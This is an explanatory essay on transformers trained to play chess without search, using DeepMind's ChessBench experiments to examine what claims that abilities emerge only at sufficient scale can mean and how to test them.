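# Do capabilities appear abruptly with scale? Evidence from transformers trained to play chess without search

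## How a transformer learns to play chess without search

Chess programs have traditionally chosen moves by searching through sequences of possible future moves. A searchless model is a neural network that chooses a move from its own evaluations, without a separate program exploring move sequences. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) described a searchless model built at Google DeepMind, with 270 million adjustable numbers and a rating of 2895 against human opponents in fast online games. They also varied the network's size and the amount of training data, and concluded that strong play "only arises at sufficient scale".

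Scale can mean the number of adjustable numbers in a network, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. The DeepMind group varied the first two. Their claim bears on a longer dispute in machine learning about whether networks gain abilities gradually as they grow, or lack an ability until they reach some size and then show it fairly suddenly. Chess suits the question because it has fine-grained measures of strength and engines that can grade any move. But the growth curves are hard to interpret without knowing what the network learned, what data it was trained on, and how much "without search" rules out.

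### Search in Stockfish and AlphaZero

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, trace the design of chess engines back to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 split the choice of a move into search and evaluation. Evaluation scores a position, for instance by counting material and weighing the safety of the kings. Search builds a tree of every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on until time runs out. The engine evaluates the positions at the tips of the tree and passes the scores back towards the root, assuming each side will pick its best move. Positions in the DeepMind data have about 29 legal moves on average, so the tree already contains some 700,000 sequences after two moves by each side.

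Alpha-beta pruning cuts this down. Suppose the engine has found one move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that one reply to a second move wins a rook for the opponent, it can reject that second move without looking at the remaining replies. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched this way. Stockfish, the strongest engine of recent years, does too, although its developers have added a neural network to the evaluation, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). In a critique of the DeepMind result, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) puts Stockfish's speed at roughly 5 million positions a second on a four-core processor.

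AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, kept the search but learned its evaluations from games against itself. Its policy network gives every move a probability, and its value network estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that the policy network gives a high probability, that have done well so far, or that earlier simulations explored little. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the value network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average for each move on the path. After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move it visited most.

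Chess engines usually gain many hundreds of rating points from search. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero had a rating of 2502 with 400 simulations per move, 1853 with the value network alone and 1620 with the policy network alone. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a wider gap for another self-play network, from 1658 without search to 3251 at 100,000 searches per move. A searchless model has to make up for this difference through better evaluations alone.

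### Transformers, parameters and supervised training

A neural network is a long formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are mostly words or fragments of words in a language model and are the characters of a line describing the board in the chess model. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In every layer, attention lets each token's list take in information from the others, with weights that the network computes from the lists themselves. The list for a king in one corner can therefore take in information about a bishop in the opposite corner. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. One run through the layers is called a forward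 pass, and it takes the same amount of computation however complicated the position is.

In supervised training, every example comes with an answer that the trainers treat as correct. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the answers, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced this error, called the loss. It repeats this millions of times. In the DeepMind experiment, the answers came from Stockfish 16, which served as the oracle, and the network learned without playing any games.

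### The ChessBench recipe

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games played in February 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. The players were mostly humans of widely varying strength, but the method uses only the positions from their games, not the moves they chose. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. For every legal move in each position, the group ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action-values. The work would have taken a single processor about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years. The group later released the dataset as ChessBench.

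Stockfish normally states its evaluations in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. The group converted them with a formula that Lichess uses:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A one-pawn advantage converts to a 59% chance of winning, and a three-pawn advantage to 75%. The group entered 100% wherever Stockfish had found a forced mate, no matter how long the mate would take, and this caused problems later.

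The network receives the position as 77 tokens derived from FEN, a standard one-line notation for chess positions, which the group padded to a fixed length. Sixty-four tokens represent the squares, and the other thirteen record whose turn it is, the remaining castling rights, a possible en passant capture and two move counters. The move under evaluation takes one more token, from a list of 1,968 possible moves. The input doesn't include the rule that bishops move diagonally, so the network has to learn such regularities from the values.

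The win chance then has to become a choice among fixed answers. The group cut the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. For a position s and a move a, let z be the bin that contains Stockfish's value. The loss on that example is

−log P(z | s, a),

where P is the probability that the network gave to the bin. The loss is zero if the network put all its probability on the right bin, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards nothing. With logarithms to base 2, a network that spread its probability evenly over all 128 bins would have a loss of 7.

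The main networks have 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, and the larger ones did better on every measure. The main part of the 2024 text gives their training length as ten million batches of 4,096 examples, or 2.67 passes through the data, but the appendix gives it as twenty million batches.

### One position, step by step

In a simple endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is to move and has 20 legal moves. Rook to e8 is checkmate, because the black king's own pawns shut it in. Rook to e7 looks active but loses at once, because Black gives check on a1, White can only block on e1, and Black captures there with mate. Most of the other moves leave the game about level.

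An ordinary program that contains the rules of chess lists the 20 moves. The network then runs once for each move, with the same 77 position tokens and a different move token each time. Each run returns 128 probabilities, one for each bin. The program multiplies each bin's value by its probability and adds the results to get the move's expected action-value. In an invented example, the network gives rook to e8 a 90% probability of falling in the top bin, whose midpoint is 99.6%, and a 10% probability of falling in a bin near 90%. The expected value is 0.9 × 99.6 + 0.1 × 90, or 98.6%. A quiet pawn move with 60% of the probability near 50% and 40% near 55% has an expected value of 52%. The program plays the move with the highest expected value, which here is rook to e8, the mate.

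Stockfish gives rook to e7 a value of about zero because its search has found the check, the block and the capture that follow. The network is trained on that value without the moves that justify it. To predict such values on new boards, it has to respond to features such as a shut-in king and an undefended first rank, and a network that hasn't learned to do this may well rate the move as sound.

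### How to measure a chess model

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. When a player with rating R meets an opponent with rating R_opponent, the expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, which means odds of ten to one. Only the difference enters the formula, so a rating has no meaning apart from the pool of players in which it arose. Ruoss and colleagues let their models play on Lichess and also held a tournament of their own among seven programs, with 400 games for each pairing. They computed the tournament ratings with BayesElo, a program that fits ratings to a set of results, and anchored the scale to the largest model's Lichess rating against other programs. A player that always picks the top move would repeat the same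 games, so in the first five moves of each game the models chose with a little randomness among moves of nearly equal value.

The rating depends heavily on the pool of opponents. The model that reached 2895 against humans on Lichess reached only 2299 against bots. *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess*, a LessWrong post, argued that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than international chess federation ratings at equal skill, so it disputed the label "grandmaster", which requires a federation rating of 2500. Members of the DeepMind team replied that the model had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, and the poster accepted the answer. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, still prefer "master" because nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls.

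Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the model plays every move of the solution correctly. The usual exception to matching the solution is a mate in one, where any mating move counts, according to *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), by the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. The DeepMind set holds 10,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867, which Lichess derives from how often people solve each puzzle.

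Action accuracy is simpler: the share of test positions in which the model picks the move that Stockfish rates highest. The largest DeepMind model does so in 69.4% of them. Kendall's tau looks at the whole list of legal moves. It takes every pair of moves in a position and compares the model's order with Stockfish's:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for complete reversal and 0 for no relation. The largest model averages 0.300, which means, ties aside, that it puts about 65% of pairs of moves in the right order. Tau gives the order of two hopeless moves the same weight as the order of the two best ones, so even a strong player can have a tau this low.

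These measures usually rise together, but not always. Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong searchless network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points.

### Three things to predict

Besides action-values, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on state-values and on imitation of the best move, also called behavioural cloning. A state-value network takes a position without a move and outputs the chance of winning for the side to move. To choose a move, a program makes each legal move on an internal board, runs the network on every resulting position and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance of winning. An imitation network outputs a probability for each of the 1,968 moves and is trained to put as much probability as possible on Stockfish's first choice. The program runs it once and plays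 the most probable legal move. The table compares the targets for networks with 9 million parameters. The Elo columns give the lead over imitation.

| Target | Input | Runs per move | Puzzle accuracy (same games) | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | position and move | one per legal move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| State-value | position | one per legal move | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
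| Imitation of best move | position | one | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Networks trained on action-values do clearly best when all the networks learn from the same games. Most of that advantage comes from having more data, since each position supplies one state-value but about 29 action-values. When the group gave every network 40 million examples, the difference between action-values and state-values was within the margin of error. Imitation still did worse. Its label for the endgame above would be "rook to e8", which doesn't show that rook to e7 is a disaster and a pawn move harmless. The group suspects that training on the oracle's full distribution over moves, instead of only its top move, would largely close the gap, but did not try it.

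### What "without search" covers

The phrase "without search" best fits imitation, where one forward pass yields a move. The action-value model takes more computation because it runs a pass for each legal move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use 20 passes per move as a conservative average. Still, each pass evaluates one move from the current position, and the procedure never considers a reply, so it doesn't examine sequences of moves. Strong play doesn't depend on evaluating every legal move, either. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network that reached a rating of 2374 with a single pass per move, in a tournament where DeepMind's largest model was rated 2299. Letting the same network evaluate every legal move took 20 times the computation and added 92 points.

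State-value prediction is harder to describe as search-free, because the program must use the rules of chess to step forward to the next position. In the first version of their paper, Ruoss and colleagues concede that this "may be considered a version of 1-step search", and they limit the claim to the action-value and imitation models. The distinction is a fine one, because a network that receives a position and a move has enough information to work out the next position within its own layers. Miłosz and colleagues class the DeepMind method as a one-ply value lookup, a ply being one move by one side. The comparison on equal data suggests that the explicit step forward makes little difference, since the lead over imitation was 264 points with it and 252 without it, each with a margin of 22.

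Stockfish also chose moves in some of the games. Every forced mate has the value 100%, so the network's training gives it no preference for a mate in three over a mate in five. It also keeps no record of the plan behind its previous move, so it can drift between winning plans until the game ends in a draw, or even in a loss after a late mistake. The group therefore added a rule for play against humans and bots. If the five best moves all have predicted values above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agrees, plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. Goldberg objects that this brings search back into a player meant to work without it, and strictly speaking he is right. The rule applies only once the network has reached an overwhelming position, so it cannot explain how the model got there. But it does protect the rating against squandered wins, so the Lichess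 figures describe a searchless player with a search-based aid for finishing games. Puzzle and action accuracy do not depend on the rule in the same way, since they score the network's own choices.

A second aid handles draws by repetition. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current board, so it cannot detect repetition. The program therefore records past positions and, without any search, sets the value of a move that repeats one to 50%.

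By far the most search went into producing the training data. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each label, enough to evaluate about 250,000 positions by Goldberg's estimate of its speed, and the network learned from 15.3 billion such labels. "Without search" therefore describes only how the finished model plays. Goldberg concludes that the experiment is not evidence that a network could reach this level by watching games. He also argues that the network did not learn the rules of chess, because nobody can learn the repetition rule from single boards without the moves that led to them. Both points are correct, but neither affects the question of how strength grows with scale. Ciancarini and Pareschi stress that strong moves alone are not enough to establish whether the layers look ahead in some way.

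### Whether the model memorised its positions

The overlap between training and test data suggests that the network does not owe its strength to memorizing the 530 million positions it was trained on. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle set occur in the training data, and that figure counts boards, without their solutions. The largest model solves 93.5% of the puzzles. Even if it had solved every overlapping puzzle from memory, its accuracy on the rest would still be above 93%. The overlap is larger for the ordinary test positions, at 14.7%, mostly because people keep playing the same openings. If the model had recalled the best move in all the overlapping positions, it would still have found Stockfish's choice in about 64% of the new ones.

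The largest network would have difficulty memorizing its training data, which contains about 57 action-values for every parameter. When Ruoss and colleagues let positions appear in the training data as often as they do in real games, so that common openings were repeated many times, the puzzle accuracy of a 9-million-parameter model fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

Looking for exact matches is a narrow test, because a position that differs from a training example by one irrelevant pawn counts as new, and the network may handle it by resemblance. Fischer random chess is a tougher test because it shuffles the pieces on the back rank, which makes opening knowledge useless. On Lichess, the 9-million-parameter model fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in this variant. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* studies a similar network with Stockfish 17 as its oracle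 and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that such models can recombine what they have learned on unfamiliar boards. Stored positions cannot account for the puzzle results, but the 515-point drop shows that the smallest model's skill is closely tied to the kinds of position that ordinary games produce.

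## What it can mean that an ability appears only at sufficient scale

Ruoss and colleagues did not always word their claim about sufficient scale in the same way. In their list of contributions it also covers "robust generalization", and in the conclusion of a later version strong capabilities "only emerge at sufficient dataset and model scale". No version gives a rating at which play becomes strong or a size that would be sufficient. At least five claims fit the words:

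1. Improvement: larger models do better than smaller ones.
2. Required scale: there is a smallest scale at which models trained by a given recipe reach a stated level.
3. Sharp rise: performance climbs from near the floor to near the ceiling within a small, stated factor of scale.
4. Break: the curve jumps or changes slope, and still does so on a continuous measure of performance.
5. Unpredictability: nobody could have forecast the result from smaller models.

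The first is almost trivially true, while the last would worry anyone deciding whether a larger model is safe to build. The five are easy to confuse because a single graph can suggest all of them.

### Three invented families of chess models

Suppose a laboratory trains two families of searchless models, each with a fixed recipe, and rates them all in the same pool of opponents.

| Parameters | Steady family (Elo) | Late-bending family (Elo) |
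|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1200 | 1200 |
| 10 million | 1600 | 1300 |
| 100 million | 2000 | 1400 |
| 1 billion | 2400 | 1700 |

The steady family gains 400 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If "strong" means a rating of at least 2000, then strong play appears only at 100 million parameters. With a threshold of 1900 it would appear at 56 million, and with a threshold of 2100 at 178 million. Every rating on the line has a required scale, but the rise is steady throughout, so the first three rows are enough to forecast the fourth.

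The late-bending family gains 100 points per tenfold increase up to 100 million parameters and 300 after that. Someone extrapolating from the first three rows would predict 1500 at a billion parameters, which is 200 points too low. So this family has a break and a surprising last result, but no sharp rise. Even after the bend, it gains more slowly than the steady family.

In a third family, the laboratory records the share of endgames each model wins against a fixed opponent. Every doubling of the parameters multiplies the odds of winning by 16.

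| Parameters (millions) | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgames won | 0.02% | 0.4% | 6% | 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

The share of endgames won rises from 10% to 90% as parameters increase only threefold, from about 58 to 173 million, which is sharp by most standards. But the logarithm of the odds follows a straight line against the logarithm of size, so there is no break, and anyone who knows this can predict the later results from the first three. The forecast depends on measuring very small shares, which takes many endgames. The smallest model would win about 24 of 100,000 endgames. With only 100 endgames, the two smallest models would probably win none, and a forecaster would see no improvement between them.

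Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) derive a similar curve for language models. If the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the chance of getting L independent tokens right is

exp(−L · (c/N)^α),

where c and α are constants. With α = 10, the value in the slides' illustration, the climb from 10% to 90% takes a 1.4-fold increase in parameters. With α = 1 it takes a 22-fold increase. The form is equally predictable in both cases.

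Improving with scale is also different from having a required scale for a given level. A family of models whose rating levels off just below 1900 may improve at every step and never reach 2000. Another family may reach 2000 at one size, overfit and fall back at the next, and recover later. A sharp rise does imply a required scale for each level it passes through. The reverse doesn't follow, because a family that improves steadily also has a required scale for each level it passes through.

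### Where "emergent ability" comes from

The usual term for abilities that appear with scale, "emergent", comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper adapts the idea from a blog post by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and traces it back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists five earlier works from 2021 and 2022 that use the word in the same way. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), one of these, by Ganguli and colleagues, found that the overall loss of language models falls smoothly with scale while results on individual tasks often jump.

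Taken literally, the definition means little more than that an ability requires a certain scale. The ability to score 50% against an opponent rated 2000 is absent from the steady family at 10 million parameters and present at 100 million, so it would count as emergent. CSET points out that the wording includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly intended both. By the same wording, a professional basketball player's skills are emergent because he didn't have them at age five. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that it could help to name a threshold size, since any network with one or two parameters performs at chance.

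Elsewhere in their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues add two features to the required scale in their definition. They write that performance stays near chance up to a critical threshold and then rises sharply to well above chance, which they compare to a phase transition. They also hold that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Performance well above chance can still be far below a perfect score; on one test of truthfulness, the jump took the largest model just over 20% above chance.

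They infer unpredictability from the definition ("thus"), but it doesn't follow, because an ability can be absent from small models and still be easy to forecast, as in the steady family. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) treats sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties and attributes both to how researchers score the answers. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) also separates the sharp increase from the question of where it will occur.

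Wei and colleagues looked for a break, although the definition doesn't require one. For six tasks they measured the loss as well as the score. The loss improved even at sizes where the score stayed near chance, so the small models were getting better in a way that the score didn't reflect. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. Wei later pointed to one of these tasks, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, as a case where the kink in the loss is large and hard to predict. This is some evidence of a real break, but only for a few tasks.

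The best example for those who think scale brings surprises is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the problem, and suggested building a different kind of model. PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. The episode shows that specialists can misread scores that stay flat as models grow, but not that a finer measure would also have misled them.

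The survey *Emergence* (2025) credits the 2022 definition with making the idea "concrete and rigorous". That is generous, because two of the definition's co-authors sorted 210 tasks by hand into emergent and not emergent, and they conceded that "near-random" was open to interpretation. Playing chess was among the tasks on which even the largest language models of the time did no better than chance.

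### The objection from complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that in the sciences the term comes from, a property is emergent if it allows a new and much shorter description of a system, one that predicts the system's behaviour without the fine detail. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and mass to calculate how it flows, without tracking individual molecules. They object to using the term for sudden improvement, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A program missing its last loop may fail every test until a programmer adds the loop, but the resulting jump in performance would not count as emergence.

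They would accept as evidence compressed internal representations that the network uses to do the task. One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. That experiment did not vary scale. The case is also unsettled, because later work described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb.

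Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, concludes, to the contrary, that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics and biology. But he too places emergence in the network's internal dynamics, and considers the argument over metrics irrelevant. If that is the right place to look, a chart of chess ratings, smooth or not, can neither establish nor rule out that an ability is emergent in the older sense.

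The objection does not refute any of the five claims, since Wei and colleagues were free to define the word in their own way. It does weaken the comparison with phase transitions. Water freezes as one quantity, its temperature, falls. Krakauer and colleagues point out that scale is not a single quantity like temperature, because it stands for a large collection of interdependent text, parameters or both.

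### Which axis, and by what factor

Two families of language models from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, show how much it matters whether scale is measured in parameters or computation. On an exam covering 57 subjects, the models with about 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the largest model in each family did far better. The largest Gopher has 280 billion parameters and the largest Chinchilla has 70 billion, but both took about 5 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The two families' scores therefore rise above guessing at about the same amount of computation, but at parameter counts that differ by a factor of four.

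How abruptly an ability seems to appear also depends on which measure of scale is on the horizontal axis. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples processed. Tripling the parameters therefore triples computation if every model in a family sees the same number of examples, but multiplies it by nine if the number of examples grows in proportion to the parameters. Wei and colleagues did not use the amount of data as an axis because many model families use the same number of training examples at every size.

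Whether an ability seems to appear abruptly can also depend on whether the scale axis is linear or logarithmic. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) gives the example of a model whose accuracy in percent is 25 + 0.3X, where X is the number of parameters. If X is in billions, accuracy is 25.3% at 1 billion parameters, 28% at 10 billion, 55% at 100 billion and 100% at 250 billion. The graph is a straight line on a linear axis, but it looks flat at first and then rises steeply on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Wei replies that developers do scale their models by multiples (PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and that one of his arithmetic examples still spikes on a linear axis.

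Both points are fair, and stating the factor by which model size grows during the rise avoids the disagreement. If performance rises in a straight line from the floor at zero parameters, it is 10% of the way up at a tenth of the final size and 90% of the way up at nine tenths, which is a ninefold increase in size. A rise "within a factor of ten" therefore need not be faster than proportional growth, and a claim of sharpness needs a factor well below nine.

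GPT-3's results on three-digit addition are a standard example of a sudden jump. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Relative to model size, though, the steeper increase is the first one, from 1% to 8% with about twice the parameters. The increase from 8% to 80% is slower than proportional, since accuracy growing in proportion to size would have reached 100% at 175 billion.

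Gaps between the tested sizes can mislead in the same way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula for "breakthroughness", a score that the creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, introduced to detect sudden improvement:

B = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes),

with a minus sign if the highest result comes from a smaller model than the lowest. For the six endgame models above, B is about 18. If the laboratory had tested only the models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, B would be 2. The networks are the same in both cases.

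### Why a break may give no warning

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give the idea of a break an exact form. With a single break, the error y at scale x is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

The constant a is the error that remains at any scale, and b sets the starting height. Well below scale d, the last factor is almost 1 and the removable error falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. So the break is at d, the slope changes by c₁, and f determines how gradually it changes.

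If c₁ = 1 and a model is at half the scale of the break, then with f = 1 the approaching break has already cut the removable error by a third. With f = 0.1, the reduction is only about 0.01%, which no experiment would distinguish from chance variation. Smaller models therefore show signs of a gradual break, but they may offer nothing from which to extrapolate a sharp one. The only warning might then come from another model family that has already passed a similar break.

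A forecast can also fail because of the method used to make it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many scaling curves stay flat near their starting value and only gradually begin to follow a power law, a shape that the simplest formulas cannot reproduce. Someone who fits such a formula will therefore mispredict the curve even if it is perfectly smooth. How far the forecast extrapolates also matters. Wei notes that GPT-4's developers could predict its loss in some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the computation, whereas nobody could predict certain behaviours even from models with half the computation.

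### A test for each claim

All five tests require models trained by the same recipe, and differences larger than those between repeated training runs.

| Claim | Test to pass | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Larger models score higher on the same measure | A larger model does no better |
| Required scale | For a level fixed in advance and a named axis, models just below a certain scale fall short and models at that scale succeed | A smaller model reaches the level |
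| Sharp rise | With closely spaced sizes, the climb from 10% to 90% of the range takes a stated factor well below nine on a named axis | The climb takes a ninefold increase or more |
| Break | On a continuous measure, with several sizes on each side, a curve with a bend or jump fits clearly better than one without | A single smooth trend fits equally well |
| Unpredictability | Forecasts by stated methods, using only models smaller by a stated factor, miss by more than their margin of error | A reasonable method gets it right from the same small models |

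## What the DeepMind experiment found when size and data were varied

The DeepMind group varied scale in two experiments. In one, it trained three networks, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, on all 10 million games. In the other, it trained networks of six sizes, from 400,000 to 34 million parameters, each separately on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. The experiments used different training setups and share only one network size, 9 million parameters, so their results don't form a single curve from 400,000 to 270 million parameters.

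### Three networks trained on 10 million games

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, reports the ratings and puzzle accuracies below for the three large networks. Width is how many numbers a network keeps for each token.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tournament rating (Elo) | Puzzle accuracy | Puzzles failed |
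|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 95.4% | 4.6% |

The first version of the paper put the largest network's puzzle accuracy slightly lower, at 93.5%. By the Elo formula, the middle network should score about 79% against the smallest, and the largest about 56% against the middle one.

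At first sight the gains seem to dry up, from 234 points to 40. But the first step multiplies the parameters by 15 and the second only doubles them. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases it took gives

(2259 − 2025) / log₁₀(136/9) = 234 / 1.18 ≈ 198 points per tenfold,

(2299 − 2259) / log₁₀(270/136) = 40 / 0.298 ≈ 134 points per tenfold.

The second figure is very uncertain. The margins of error on the last two ratings combine to about 22 points, or 74 points per tenfold increase in size after dividing by 0.298. Even the top of that range, 208, is barely above the earlier figure of 198, so the ratings show no sign that progress speeds up with size. They don't establish a slowdown either. At the earlier pace, the largest network would have been rated about 2318. Its actual rating was 19 points lower, which is less than the margin of error.

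All three networks were trained on the same number of examples, so training computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The gains per tenfold increase in parameters are therefore roughly the same as the gains per tenfold increase in computation.

The puzzle results are even more regular. The share of failed puzzles fell by 45% per tenfold increase in parameters, both between the first two networks and between the last two. Such a close match is partly luck, because the failure rates of the last two networks differ by only 0.9 percentage points. But it would be unlikely if the curve were about to bend upwards or flatten out.

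The two steps increased size in different ways, though. From 9 to 136 million parameters, the networks became four times as wide and kept their 8 layers, while from 136 to 270 million they kept their width and doubled their layers. If width and depth add different amounts of strength per parameter, the figures of 198 and 134 measure different things, and comparing them would tell us little about the effect of size itself. The group also trained all three networks with the same learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters. The best learning rate often depends on a network's size, so the comparison may favour whichever network the chosen rate suited best.

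Loss, the continuous measure, also fell as the networks got larger, on both the training positions and new ones, and none of the three networks overfitted. In the plots from the paper's first version, loss starts near 7, the value for pure guessing, and falls to roughly 3. The curves stop at about 6 million batches, which is less than either training length given in that version, so they don't show whether the largest network was still improving when its training ended.

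### Eighteen smaller networks

The grid included networks with 400,000, 1 million, 2 million, 7 million, 9 million and 34 million parameters. Each network trained for 5 million steps on batches of 1,024 examples, or 5.12 billion examples in total. The smallest dataset holds 17.4 million action-values, so training on it used each one about 295 times.

| Games | Action-values | Passes through the data | Action-values per parameter, 400,000 parameters | Same, 7 million | Same, 34 million |
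|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.4 million | 295 | 43 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 168 million | 30 | 420 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 1.61 billion | 3.2 | 4,016 | 229 | 47 |

The group plotted accuracy on a smaller set of 1,000 puzzles over the course of training. Training on more games raised the final accuracy at every network size. Larger networks generally did better, except when trained on 10,000 games, where those with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit as training went on.

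Individual values have to be read off a curve or inferred from a related experiment. The best-supported value is about 83%, the accuracy of the 9-million-parameter network trained on 1 million games. A table of design variants in the paper's first version lists 83.3% for a network of the same size, trained on the same number of games for the same number of steps. This is consistent with the plots, where the last mark on the accuracy axis is 80%.

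*Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives rough bounds for the other combinations of size and data. It compares the DeepMind transformers with a small chess network built around the wiring diagram of a fruit fly larva's brain. That network solved 59% of the puzzles after training on 10,000 games, 61% after 100,000 and 63% after 1 million. It beat the smallest transformer, which has 400,000 parameters, at all three amounts of data. The smallest transformer must therefore have scored below 63% even on 1 million games, at least 20 points behind the 9-million-parameter transformer. Yu and colleagues describe their network's result on 10,000 games as nearly ten times better than any transformer's, which would put the best transformer at around 6%.

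That figure may be somewhat low. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained the action-value model with 7 million parameters and 8 layers and tested it on 10,000 puzzles. The model solved 12.7% of them after training on 10,000 games and 24.3% after training on 100,000. Its rating in a tournament among their own programs rose by 227 points, from 1294 to 1521. The gain depended heavily on what the network learned to predict. It was 392 points for imitation and only 50 for state-values.

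Ye and colleagues' accuracies of 13% on 10,000 games and 24% on 100,000 are not directly comparable with DeepMind's 83% on 1 million, because the two groups designed and trained their networks differently. In the DeepMind networks, every token can take in information from every other token. Ye and colleagues used a language-model design, in which a token takes in information only from those before it. They also trained until the results stopped improving instead of for a fixed number of steps. These differences may explain part of the apparent jump between 100,000 and 1 million games.

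### Why larger networks did worse on 10,000 games

A network can lower its training loss by learning regularities that hold on other boards, such as the danger to a king shut in behind its own pawns. It can also do so by memorizing details of individual boards, for instance that one with a black pawn on a6 and a white bishop on g5 belongs in bin 71. Memorized details don't help on a new board, and they can do harm if a chance resemblance makes the network's prediction too confident. When the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new positions rises, the network is overfitting.

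The largest network in the grid had 34 million parameters and only 17.4 million action-values to learn from, or about two parameters per value. It trained on each one 295 times. Memorizing individual values is easy under these conditions, and once the network has learned the regularities that the data can support, memorization is the only way left to reduce the training loss.

The published plots suggest that this can end very badly, because their axis for the loss on new positions runs from 1 to 16. These networks sorted values into 32 bins instead of 128, so giving every bin equal probability results in a loss of 5. A loss well above 5 means the network confidently predicted wrong values.

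Neither repetition nor size alone can explain the overfitting. The networks with up to 2 million parameters also went through the small dataset 295 times without overfitting, and the network with 34 million parameters did not overfit when trained on 100,000 games. The pattern would fit a rule in which overfitting starts once a network has fewer than about three or four action-values per parameter. It would fit equally well a rule in which larger networks overfit after fewer repetitions.

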